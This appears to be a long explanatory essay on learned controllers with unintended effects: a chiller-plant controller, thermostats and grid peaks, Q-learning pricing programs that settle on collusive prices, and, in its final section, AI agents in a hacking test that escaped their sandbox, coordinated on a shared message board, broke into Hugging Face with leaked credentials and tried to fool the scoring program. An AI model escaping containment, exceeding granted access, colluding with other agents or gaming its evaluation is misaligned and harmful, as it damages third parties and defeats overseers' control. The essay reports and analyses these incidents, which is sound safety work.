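score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / nᵣ,

where the average covers all the relationships and data points, and nᵣ puts relationship r on a common scale. A lower score is better. This score, and not the usual prediction error, became the main test of whether to deploy a new model.

The tests covered only effects that people already understood well enough to predict. They also changed one setting at a time, so a network could pass them and still be wrong about the effect of changing several together. But they check what the network predicts when someone changes an action, which makes them much closer to the controller's real task than a forecasting test.

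The researchers fixed the fault by removing inputs, because the extra measurements had let the networks predict well without learning what the settings do. They kept 50 of the plant's 176 measurements. For each group of predictions, they began with the settings that directly affect it, then added informative measurements that were not significant confounders, meaning variables that influence both the settings and the result. Predicting water flow, for instance, may require little more than the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while predicting energy use requires almost every setting. Ordinary prediction error sometimes increased, but the researchers accepted this because the networks' predictions now responded to changes in the settings.

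The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team then discarded the records from when fixed rules controlled the plant and trained only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control. This left roughly a tenth as much data, but BCOOLER had tried many more actions. Luo and colleagues suspect that settings in the old records were too closely correlated for a network to separate the pumps' effect from everything else.

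No one knows how much each repair helped. To measure that, the researchers would have had to run different versions of BCOOLER through a range of weather, and the trials were too short. The plant also kept changing as dirt built up in the chillers and sensors drifted.

### Limits that managers had never written down

BCOOLER's only objective was to minimise energy use, so comfort and everything else the managers wanted had to be set as constraints. If they forgot to constrain something, BCOOLER could make it worse while saving energy, as the theorem on omitted attributes describes.

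The team and the facility managers wrote 59 limits on settings and 24 on readings. BCOOLER could always meet the limits on settings because it chose the settings itself. The limits on readings were harder to meet because the water temperature in 15 minutes also depends on the weather and the people in the building. BCOOLER would meet these only if its predictions were right, and the managers tolerated small violations.

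Managers could easily recognise a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every possible problem in advance, let alone as formulas. Some of the limits were complicated. One temperature ceiling was calculated by taking a value that moved between two others as another quantity changed, adding 3, and applying an absolute maximum. Several of the numbers in this calculation could change over time. The team also found sensors that used different units from the limits that referred to them.

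The limits interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. Sometimes no candidate action satisfied all of them, and the plant went back to the fixed rules while the team looked for the conflict. The researchers also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the fixed rules, and several times found that the rules had taken an action BCOOLER would have preferred but was not allowed to take. Some of the written limits were so tight that even the fixed rules broke them. Trane and the researchers then relaxed those limits.

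Both of these checks find limits that are too strict. If a limit is missing, the search still finds plenty of candidates and energy use may look excellent, so somebody has to notice the harm in the building. This makes the trial's good result on written limits weaker evidence about anything the managers forgot to write down.

### Colder water and a misleading sensor

Some of BCOOLER's behaviour was welcome although nobody had specified it. The fixed rules kept the condenser water at a constant temperature setpoint, while BCOOLER chose lower setpoints on average. A lower setpoint makes the cooling towers use more power, but the chillers use less because they can pass heat more easily to colder water. Luo and colleagues compared moments with similar weather, demand and numbers of chillers, and found that lower setpoints went with lower overall power use. The data-centre system had also surprised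 its operators, when it used winter weather to make colder water than normal.

This worked because the objective included the power used by both the chillers and the towers. If it had included only the chillers' power, the same search would have favoured running the towers as hard as the limits allowed.

BCOOLER also compensated for a mismatch between sensors. The water's upper limit of 45°F (about 7°C) was checked with a master sensor in the supply pipe, but each chiller had its own sensor, which read 2°F higher. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that measured 43°F at the master sensor, colder than necessary. BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the master sensor's reading to 45°F.

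Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the master sensor was right. If the chiller's sensor was right and the master sensor read 2°F too low, the data would look the same and BCOOLER would make the same correction, but the water would be 2°F too warm. The limit applies to the master sensor's reading, so BCOOLER can satisfy it even when that reading is wrong. Someone would have to test the sensors against a reliable thermometer to find out which was right.

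### The decision left to fixed rules

BCOOLER's networks did not choose the number of chillers to run, which was one of the 12 settings. To prevent frequent switching, the managers allowed a chiller to turn on or off no more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, a controller must predict whether the others can keep the building cool enough for two hours. BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so they could have favoured switching a chiller off even if the building would overheat an hour later.

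The team wrote separate rules for this decision, based on expert knowledge and past data, and used the networks to choose the other settings. BCOOLER also did not control the order in which the chillers started. People could change that order only every few weeks, and they had to balance use across the chillers over several weeks.

The same basic method ran larger and more variable plants and saved energy at both sites, but this took a great deal of expert work. Engineers had to choose the measurements, write and repair the limits, work out the expected effect of each setting and clean the data. Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked. They still see the amount of work each new building needs as an obstacle to wider use, although a checklist of data faults from the first site made the second quicker to set up.

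### Newer controllers in real buildings

BCOOLER was tested in real buildings, but few other learned controllers have been. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11 per cent of reinforcement-learning studies on building control involved real buildings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that deployment in data centres also lags behind the algorithms, and that researchers rarely connect a prediction's accuracy to the energy it saves.

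In a simulation, a controller can gather varied data without disturbing anyone and try settings that nobody would risk in an occupied home. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes controllers trained in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular house. The best one then ran the heating in the real house while people lived there, and kept the temperature within the comfort range without further training. The test covered only one house, and how well a controller learns this way depends on how accurate the simulation is.

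*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the valves that let chilled water into a hotel's cooling units. The team had no physical model of the building, so they built a simulator that looked up the seven most similar moments in past records and used what had happened next. For some units, the simulator reproduced the link between hot rooms and open valves instead of the cooling that an open valve causes, because the old controller had opened valves when rooms were hot. In 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell when the valve opened, although in the real records it rose.

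Another problem was that the reward included points for using less energy than a target, so the controller could score well with the valve closed while the rooms became uncomfortable. Ali and colleagues removed those points.

Ali and colleagues have since replaced the simulator with direct training on the building's records, which they regard as always correct about cause and effect. BCOOLER's early networks are a reason to doubt this. Even accurate records of what happened cannot show the effect of a setting that the old controller never tried. As a precaution, they do penalise the new policy for moving far from the existing one.

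Since September 2026, an earlier version of the controller has been running in shadow mode on 104 units. It calculates valve positions every five minutes and the software records them, but the hotel's existing system still operates the valves. This has already exposed a distribution shift. The fans in the room units were always on in the training data, but were off 23 per cent of the time in live operation. Shadow mode can find such differences at no risk to guests, but it cannot show how the rooms would respond if the controller operated the valves. The hotel's energy meter also needs repair, so there is no evidence of savings yet.

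### Costs for the neighbours and the grid

A controller may also save energy in one place by using more in another. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) examines trials that control a few rooms and measure savings only in those rooms. If the controller lets a room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heating uses more energy. Of 80 field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled a whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow.

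The size of the error depends on the walls. Let α₁₂ be the heat that flows to the neighbouring rooms for each degree of temperature difference, and α₁₀ the heat that flows outdoors. If energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, then

overestimate / true savings = α₁₂ / α₁₀.

Khabbazi and Kircher simulated five cold days in a building where this ratio was 2. The new controller cut the heating cost of its own zone from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of $1.83. The cost of heating the rest of the building rose by $1.21, so the true saving was $0.62. In a room with no outside walls, the formula gives no true saving. The result assumes that costs rise in proportion to heat, which is reasonable for energy bills but not for charges based on peak demand.

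BCOOLER controlled the plant for whole buildings, so it did not have this problem. But its objective left out the fans that blow air through the buildings, and these may have to work harder when the chilled water is warmer.

Many small controllers together can affect the electricity grid. A smart thermostat typically lets a house cool overnight and heats it again before people get up. This may save the owner energy, but because many thermostats follow similar schedules, they create a shared peak in demand. Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating*, studied data donated by owners of Ecobee thermostats. Utility Dive reports that the average morning peak in heating demand was 40 per cent higher than in earlier estimates, which had not allowed for so many homes heating up again after an automatic night setting.

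The 40 per cent is relative to studies that used other methods, not to the same homes before they had smart thermostats. People who donate their data may also be unusual. Zhang does not consider the peak a problem yet, because few homes have electric heat pumps, but he expects it to become one as more homes switch to electric heating. Rives (2022) reports the study's estimate that about 40 per cent of American households already have smart thermostats.

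Cornell University, where Zhang works, partly solves this problem by adding random delays in its graduate housing so that the heat pumps do not all start at the same instant. But a short delay hardly lowers a long peak. If 1,000 homes each need 3 kW for an hour to warm up and all start at six o'clock, they draw 3,000 kW. If they start at random within 15 minutes, demand rises more gradually, but they still draw 3,000 kW from 6:15 to 7:00. Spreading the starts over three hours would cut the peak to about 1,000 kW, but some people would get up in a cold house. Zhang therefore recommends better insulation, which reduces the heat each home needs.

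A new input can also synchronise devices. Electricity companies can adjust demand by broadcasting small setpoint changes to thousands of air conditioners. Each unit switches on when the room reaches an upper temperature and off at a lower one. Normally the units are at different points in this cycle, but Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, explain that a sudden setpoint change can bring their cycles into line, making total demand swing up and down. They propose an algorithm that desynchronises the units again without central management or communication between them. They prove that it works for identical units, and in simulations it also worked for mixed ones.

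Trials with a few devices can miss such effects. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) gives the example of appliances that avoid the evening hour when electricity is expensive. The peak in demand falls if 1 per cent of appliances do this, but if a large share respond to the same prices, they can all switch on at the same cheaper hour and create a new peak.

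## Pricing programs that can see rivals' prices

Pricing programs can affect one another directly, because many of them receive a feed of competitors' prices. Each program's only task is to set one seller's price so that the seller earns as much as possible. In simulations, programs with such a feed have settled on prices well above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not exchange messages.

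### What a price feed changes

A seller's profit depends on what competitors charge, so their prices are an obvious input to add to a pricing program. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) notes that sellers on Amazon can retrieve any product's current and past prices with a simple query. It also cites a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

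The feed also gives the seller being watched a new way to influence the market. If seller B's program reacts to seller A's price, A's program can change B's next price by changing A's, even though it still directly sets only A's price. An engineer who inspected one program alone would miss this, because the programs affect each other through the market.

Two sellers who both charge a high price earn more than two who compete, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Undercutting stops being profitable if the other seller responds with low prices. Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by this kind of reward and punishment. Collusion is tacit if the sellers manage it without communicating.

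### Two programs in a simulated market

In the main experiment, two sellers each pay 1 for every unit they sell and choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Customers buy from one seller or the other, or buy nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, their combined profit is highest. The formula gives these profits for a single period:

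| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Seller A therefore gains 0.07 once by undercutting, but loses 0.12 if B responds and both then earn the competitive profit for even one period.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and every price a. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total profit that will follow if the program charges a in state s, with later profits counting for less. After each period the program updates the one entry it has just used:

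Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest entry for that state. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so profit one period later counts for 5 per cent less. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how far a single result moves the entry.

Suppose both prices are high and the entry for undercutting is 6.6. The program undercuts and earns 0.41, but in the new state the rival charges less and the best entry is only 6.2. The updated entry is 0.85 × 6.6 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.56. Undercutting has become slightly less attractive, even though it brought in more money that period. The program can learn this without any concept of a competitor, because the rival's price is just one of the two numbers in the state.

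Programs must also try prices that look poor, to find out what profit those prices bring. At first they choose entirely at random. The chance of a random choice in period t is exp(−βt), where β is 0.000004, so it falls to 14 per cent after 500,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, and treated learning as complete once both programs' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

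They measured the result by the profit gain

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The average was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. With three sellers it was 0.64 and with four it was 0.56. It fell below 0.6 when a further seller entered and left the market at random.

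High profits alone could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing chances to undercut. Calvano and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with programs that had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a price cut. Profits were then only slightly above the competitive level. The researchers also reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits, and with δ at 0.35 the profit gain was only 0.16. The programs priced almost competitively when collusion could not work, which suggests that they were able to learn.

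Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found a similar result with Q-learning sellers that take turns changing their prices. When he gave them more prices to choose from, they increasingly settled into repeating price cycles, with prices still above the competitive level.

### Forcing one program to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues tested how the programs respond to a price cut. After learning had finished, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both set prices using the strategies they had learned.

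The other program cut its price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it cut by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The program that had undercut also kept its price low, and both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

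After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the following period before their prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point. Each program was set up to raise its profit by filling in a table, and nobody had programmed it to punish price cuts.

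Each program succeeds at its task here, and its owner would probably be pleased. Customers bear the cost, which neither program's objective takes into account. This cost arises only when two programs learn together, so a seller who tested one program against fixed prices would not see it.

### High prices without the feed

Taking away the feed of rivals' prices may not keep prices down. The experiment without memory suggests that it would, but Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found high prices among programs that never observe a rival's price. Such programs are common. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4 per cent of sellers of best-selling Amazon products used programs that considered competitors' prices.

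Their programs treat every price as an experiment. In the basic version, a program that has charged a price n times by period t gives it the index

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

and charges the price with the highest index. The second term is large for prices it has seldom tried, so the program returns to them occasionally. This method reliably finds the best price for a monopolist. In a market with two sellers it attributes the effect of the rival's price to chance.

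In the main simulation, a seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′, where p is its own price and p′ is the rival's. Production costs nothing, the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. If one seller raises its price from 0.40 to 0.80 while the rival stays at 0.40, its sales fall from 0.36 to zero. If both make that increase, each seller's sales fall only to 0.24, and its profit rises from 0.144 to 0.192. A program that can't see the rival's price can't tell these situations apart. If the two programs happen to raise prices together, each records that it loses few customers at a high price.

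Hansen and colleagues proved that this coincidence can become permanent. In their example, two programs each choose between a high and a low price in a market with no random noise. Each program tries both prices in the first two periods. Their records are identical whether they try the prices in the same order or in opposite orders, so they calculate identical indices and make the same choice in every later period. Neither gathers further evidence about charging less than its rival, and the share of periods with the low price shrinks towards zero.

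Noise disrupts the pattern by giving the programs different records. In the simulations, with 91 possible prices, the median price was 0.47 when noise was ten times the greatest possible profit signal and 0.75 when it was a tenth of that signal. At the lower noise level, the two sellers' median prices were within a cent of each other in 69 per cent of runs.

Besides the feed, each program gets information about its rival from the seller's profit, which it has to observe to do its job and which the rival's price affects. By the broad definition of a sensor, the profit figure is a sensor for the rival's price, though a poor one. Removing an input therefore doesn't remove an effect if a related signal reaches the program another way.

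A change in how the programs experimented worked better. When each program chose a random price 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise the price with the highest average profit, prices stayed close to 0.40 at every noise level. This may explain why removing the feed worked for Calvano and colleagues, whose programs also experimented independently at random. But those programs still set high prices when they could remember what the rival had charged. A regulator would therefore need to know how a program learns as well as what data it receives.

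Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in Amazon records of 830 products. For many products, the prices of the two most prominent sellers moved closely together, while for many others they were nearly unrelated. The two sellers' prices tended to move together more, and to be higher relative to other sellers' prices, where demand seemed steadiest. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not know which programs the sellers used, and they estimated how steady demand was from the number of new reviews. They do not claim their mechanism is the only explanation.

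### Slow learning and identical programs

Q-learning is very slow. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs needed 850,000 periods on average to learn, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms probably train their programs in simulation before using them. To test how well such training transfers, they paired each trained program with an unfamiliar one. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, so little of the coordination survived. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

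Faster algorithms also weaken the objection. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulates programs that can set any price, rather than one of 15, and finds that they can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. If prices change every five minutes, that takes just under six months. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the response to a one-period price cut made the cut unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from the cut was typically a few hundredths of a per cent.

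In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that Q-learning produces these results only if competitors use the same algorithm with the same settings and possible prices, start at the same moment, and stay with that algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. Sellers who did all this would probably have agreed to it, which would make them an ordinary cartel. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet for competition agencies to be especially suspicious of pricing programs, except where firms use them to carry out an agreement or write collusion into the code.

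The objection about speed is now the weaker one. Frick's sellers still have identical costs and use the same type of algorithm, so faster learning does not show what would happen in a market with a mixture of programs. But real sellers may have identical software without any agreement, because they bought it from the same supplier.

### Whether the programs really punish

The main evidence that the programs learned to punish is their response to a forced price cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated this test with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and saw the same drop and recovery in prices. They then ran further tests with learning switched off.

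First, they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival gains from this, so it should not trigger punishment. Yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and both prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response to price rises in the same simulated market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the usual price, so this test alone is inconclusive.

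The return to the old price is also less informative than it looks. With learning off, the last two prices determine the next two, so each pair of programs follows a fixed route through the 225 states and eventually repeats itself. In 914 of the pairs, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar result in 92 per cent of sessions and took it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after a deviation.

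Next, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each program with a scripted opponent that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Of 2,048 programs, 77 per cent undercut this opponent within four periods and lost the high profits for good. The researchers could write a working punishment rule into the same 3,375-entry table by hand, so the size of the table was not the obstacle.

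Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way for each program to exploit its partner's fixed rule. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, as in the original experiment, but the best long-term plan raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported that their trained programs left almost nothing to exploit, with an average loss of 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this figure covers only single changes of price from the usual path, not plans that keep deviating. They also trained five pairs until the programs met the original stopping rule. The best plan still gained 10.4 per cent, though five pairs are too few to establish how large the gain usually is.

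Researchers concluded that high prices last because the programs stopped experimenting before they learned how to profit by deviating from them. Each program learned a habit that works only with its original partner. On a price index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level, original pairs scored 0.67 and reshuffled pairs scored 0.13.

Other work also points to poor exploration. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes of programs that consider only immediate profit. If these programs also calculate what they would have earned at other prices, their prices fall to the competitive level. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers' strategies match a rule that punishes any departure permanently. Programs can therefore learn real punishment in principle, though Calvano and colleagues never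 observed the permanent kind.

The tests of price rises and of full plans make deterrence a doubtful explanation for these programs' high prices, but leave open what more advanced programs learn. Frick's finding that deviations are unprofitable, for example, rests on one-period price cuts, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider too weak a test. Customers pay the high prices whether or not deterrence explains them. But as with the taxi route planners, good performance in familiar conditions led people to think the programs had learned more than they had.

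### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because firms rarely disclose what software they use. In Germany, though, a price-disclosure policy lets researchers and pricing programs follow every petrol station's prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study pricing software that became widely available there in 2017.

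Two of them describe the design in an article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The researchers had no list of stations that had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in four kinds of behaviour:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
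- how strongly it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. For example, a new manager might buy the software and raise prices for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an indicator of whether its head office was encouraging adoption. A head office's decision should depend less on conditions at any one station, so this measure helps separate the software's effect from local causes.

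By this estimate, adopting the software raised a station's margin (price minus cost) by about 15 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. Better demand forecasts would presumably have helped isolated stations too, so the pattern suggests that the software affected competition.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted a pricing program, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. A 2020 draft gave 28 per cent for markets with two stations. These are increases in the margin, not the pump price. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent rise would add about 3 cents.

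Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did. Their response to price rises did not change. The simulated programs responded to cuts and rises alike, so the petrol stations' behaviour looks more like deliberate deterrence than theirs does. Clark and Ershov call it "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price-matching. The researchers identified adopters partly by their faster responses, which may account for some of the change but would not obviously explain the difference between cuts and rises.

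The study is good evidence that the software raised margins where competitors all used it. It cannot show that the programs learned to do this by themselves, because nobody outside the companies knew how the programs worked or whether neighbouring stations had the same supplier. If they did, a shared program could have coordinated their prices without rival programs learning to do so. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand broke the law.

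### Language models as sellers

A firm could also let a large language model choose its prices, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) study in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts with a table of crude estimates, such a model has already learned from a great deal of text before it sets any prices.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which language models ran firms that sold several goods. The models had lasting memory and aimed to make a profit, but could not communicate directly. They still divided the market, with firms specialising in different goods. This shows that firms can avoid competing without matching prices, so a regulator who monitored only prices could overlook it. The firms chose quantities rather than prices, so the result does not show that language models would raise prices in the market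 that Calvano and colleagues studied.

*Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of language models that shop for customers. The platforms' and sellers' programs are not competitors, since the platform hosts the seller.

### What competition law covers

Most countries prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices, whether or not they use software to carry out the agreement. The law treats programs differently if they reach high prices independently. Clark and Ershov wrote in June 2023 that a firm's own decision to adopt pricing software would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions.

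Official advisers had already considered changing the law. In 2019, the United Kingdom's Digital Competition Expert Panel said that a new legal approach might become necessary if more evidence emerged of programs coordinating by themselves. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the federal government, called in 2018 for more monitoring. It suggested that, if collusion proved to be a problem, firms accused of prohibited conduct could have to prove that their software had not contributed, and the law could also extend to companies that supply the software.

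Existing law applies more easily to shared pricing software, because the supplier may act as a go-between for competitors. By 2023, tenants had brought more than 20 lawsuits in the United States against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. They claimed that the software had let landlords coordinate on higher rents.

Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can obtain a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a manager. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs before firms use them and flagging any that respond to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. Given the results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the authority would need to force a price rise as well as a price cut, and to pair the program with partners it had not trained with.

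## AI agents that left their tests and reached outside systems

Each pricing program could only set a seller's price, and BCOOLER chose among 12 settings. An AI agent's possible actions are much harder to list. Such an agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the output to the model, which writes the next command. A command can start any program, so what the agent can do depends on which systems its computer can reach, directly or through other systems.

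In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents taking hacking tests had acted against real companies or people. The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test. The three organisations had given them different access and instructions, so comparing the incidents helps to separate the possible causes.

### A hacking test with one shared server

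The largest incident involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent receives a program with a specified vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to obtain a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

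OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the access that the company thought it had granted its agents. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. The one exception was an internal server that supplied the software packages agents had to install. Agents were not supposed to have any contact with one another.

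The package server did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another and leave notes. It also had vulnerabilities that OpenAI did not know about, and agents used these to reach the public internet. By the broad definition of a sensor, the server was a sensor for what other agents were doing. It also let agents act on one another and on the outside world, though its owners thought of it as a store of software.

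| | What OpenAI intended | What agents could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other agents | No contact | Exchange messages and files through the package server |
| The internet | No direct connection | Reach public websites through the package server |
| Outside accounts | None | Log in with credentials that other people had exposed online |
| Passing the test | Attack the target through the specified vulnerability | Submit a flag they had calculated without attacking the target |

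The agents could therefore reach the internet, just as the ventilation controller could reach the office heating. OpenAI now concludes that blocking direct internet access is not enough if an agent can reach shared services with their own connections.

### Two months of warnings

Agents had been using the package server in unintended ways since the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from online files that it could not open. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent kept looking for a way to finish, and tried and failed to reach the internet through the server. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the server. Around then, an internal team noticed the notes and the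 forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' traffic overloaded the server on 4 July, and investigators then found that someone had taken administrator control of it. The intruders turned out to be the agents. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again.

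According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

The agents quickly reached the internet again after the repairs, which fits Arbital's argument about patches. Learning probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet route existed, so the model could have learned from both.

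### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account of what the agents did next is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions during a run) and a copy of the main message board. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free computing credits and could remove non-public information from the published text.

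Late on 8 July, an agent posted a request for help with a task that could not be solved as intended. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part.

The agents divided up the work, and some spent much of their time giving others assignments. They developed rules for who could change a shared file and for vetoing a risky plan. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead because nobody objected.

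On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a public dataset. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR counted 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly took part. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to some systems and downloaded four private collections of source code.

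About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack faded when many runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI discovered its part only after 19 July, when an alert led staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

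The victim detected and announced the attack before OpenAI had made the connection, so it is hard to believe that this was a stunt to advertise powerful models. Some commentators raised that possibility about incidents like this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### What the agents were looking for

Early accounts gave a simple motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's August report similarly describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found a more roundabout motive in the agents' written reasoning. (Words such as "motive" and "belief" refer here to that reasoning and to actions that fit it. What an agent writes may not fully explain what it does.)

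Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had concluded from the research paper describing ExploitGym that the scoring program would check each transcript and reject any flag not obtained through the specified vulnerability. An agent with an impossible task could not pass such a check with an honest transcript.

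The agents therefore looked for ways to mislead the scoring program, so they wanted to know how it worked. They hoped that Hugging Face held its code, or records of earlier runs that would show how it scored them. A few thought Hugging Face might also host the target programs.

The agents attacked a real company to get past a check that OpenAI had never included in its version of the test. Like the taxi route planners, they were very competent but relied on a wrong picture of their surroundings. Here, though, the mistake made their behaviour worse instead of making them fail.

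METR's evidence for this motive is reasonable but not conclusive. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. Learning about the scoring program was the main motive for roughly 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent, but METR concedes that the two were often hard to tell apart. The classifying model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of it had joined the attack. The investigators did not have time to inspect its classifications in detail. It is much more certain that the agents wanted to pass tasks they could not solve as intended.

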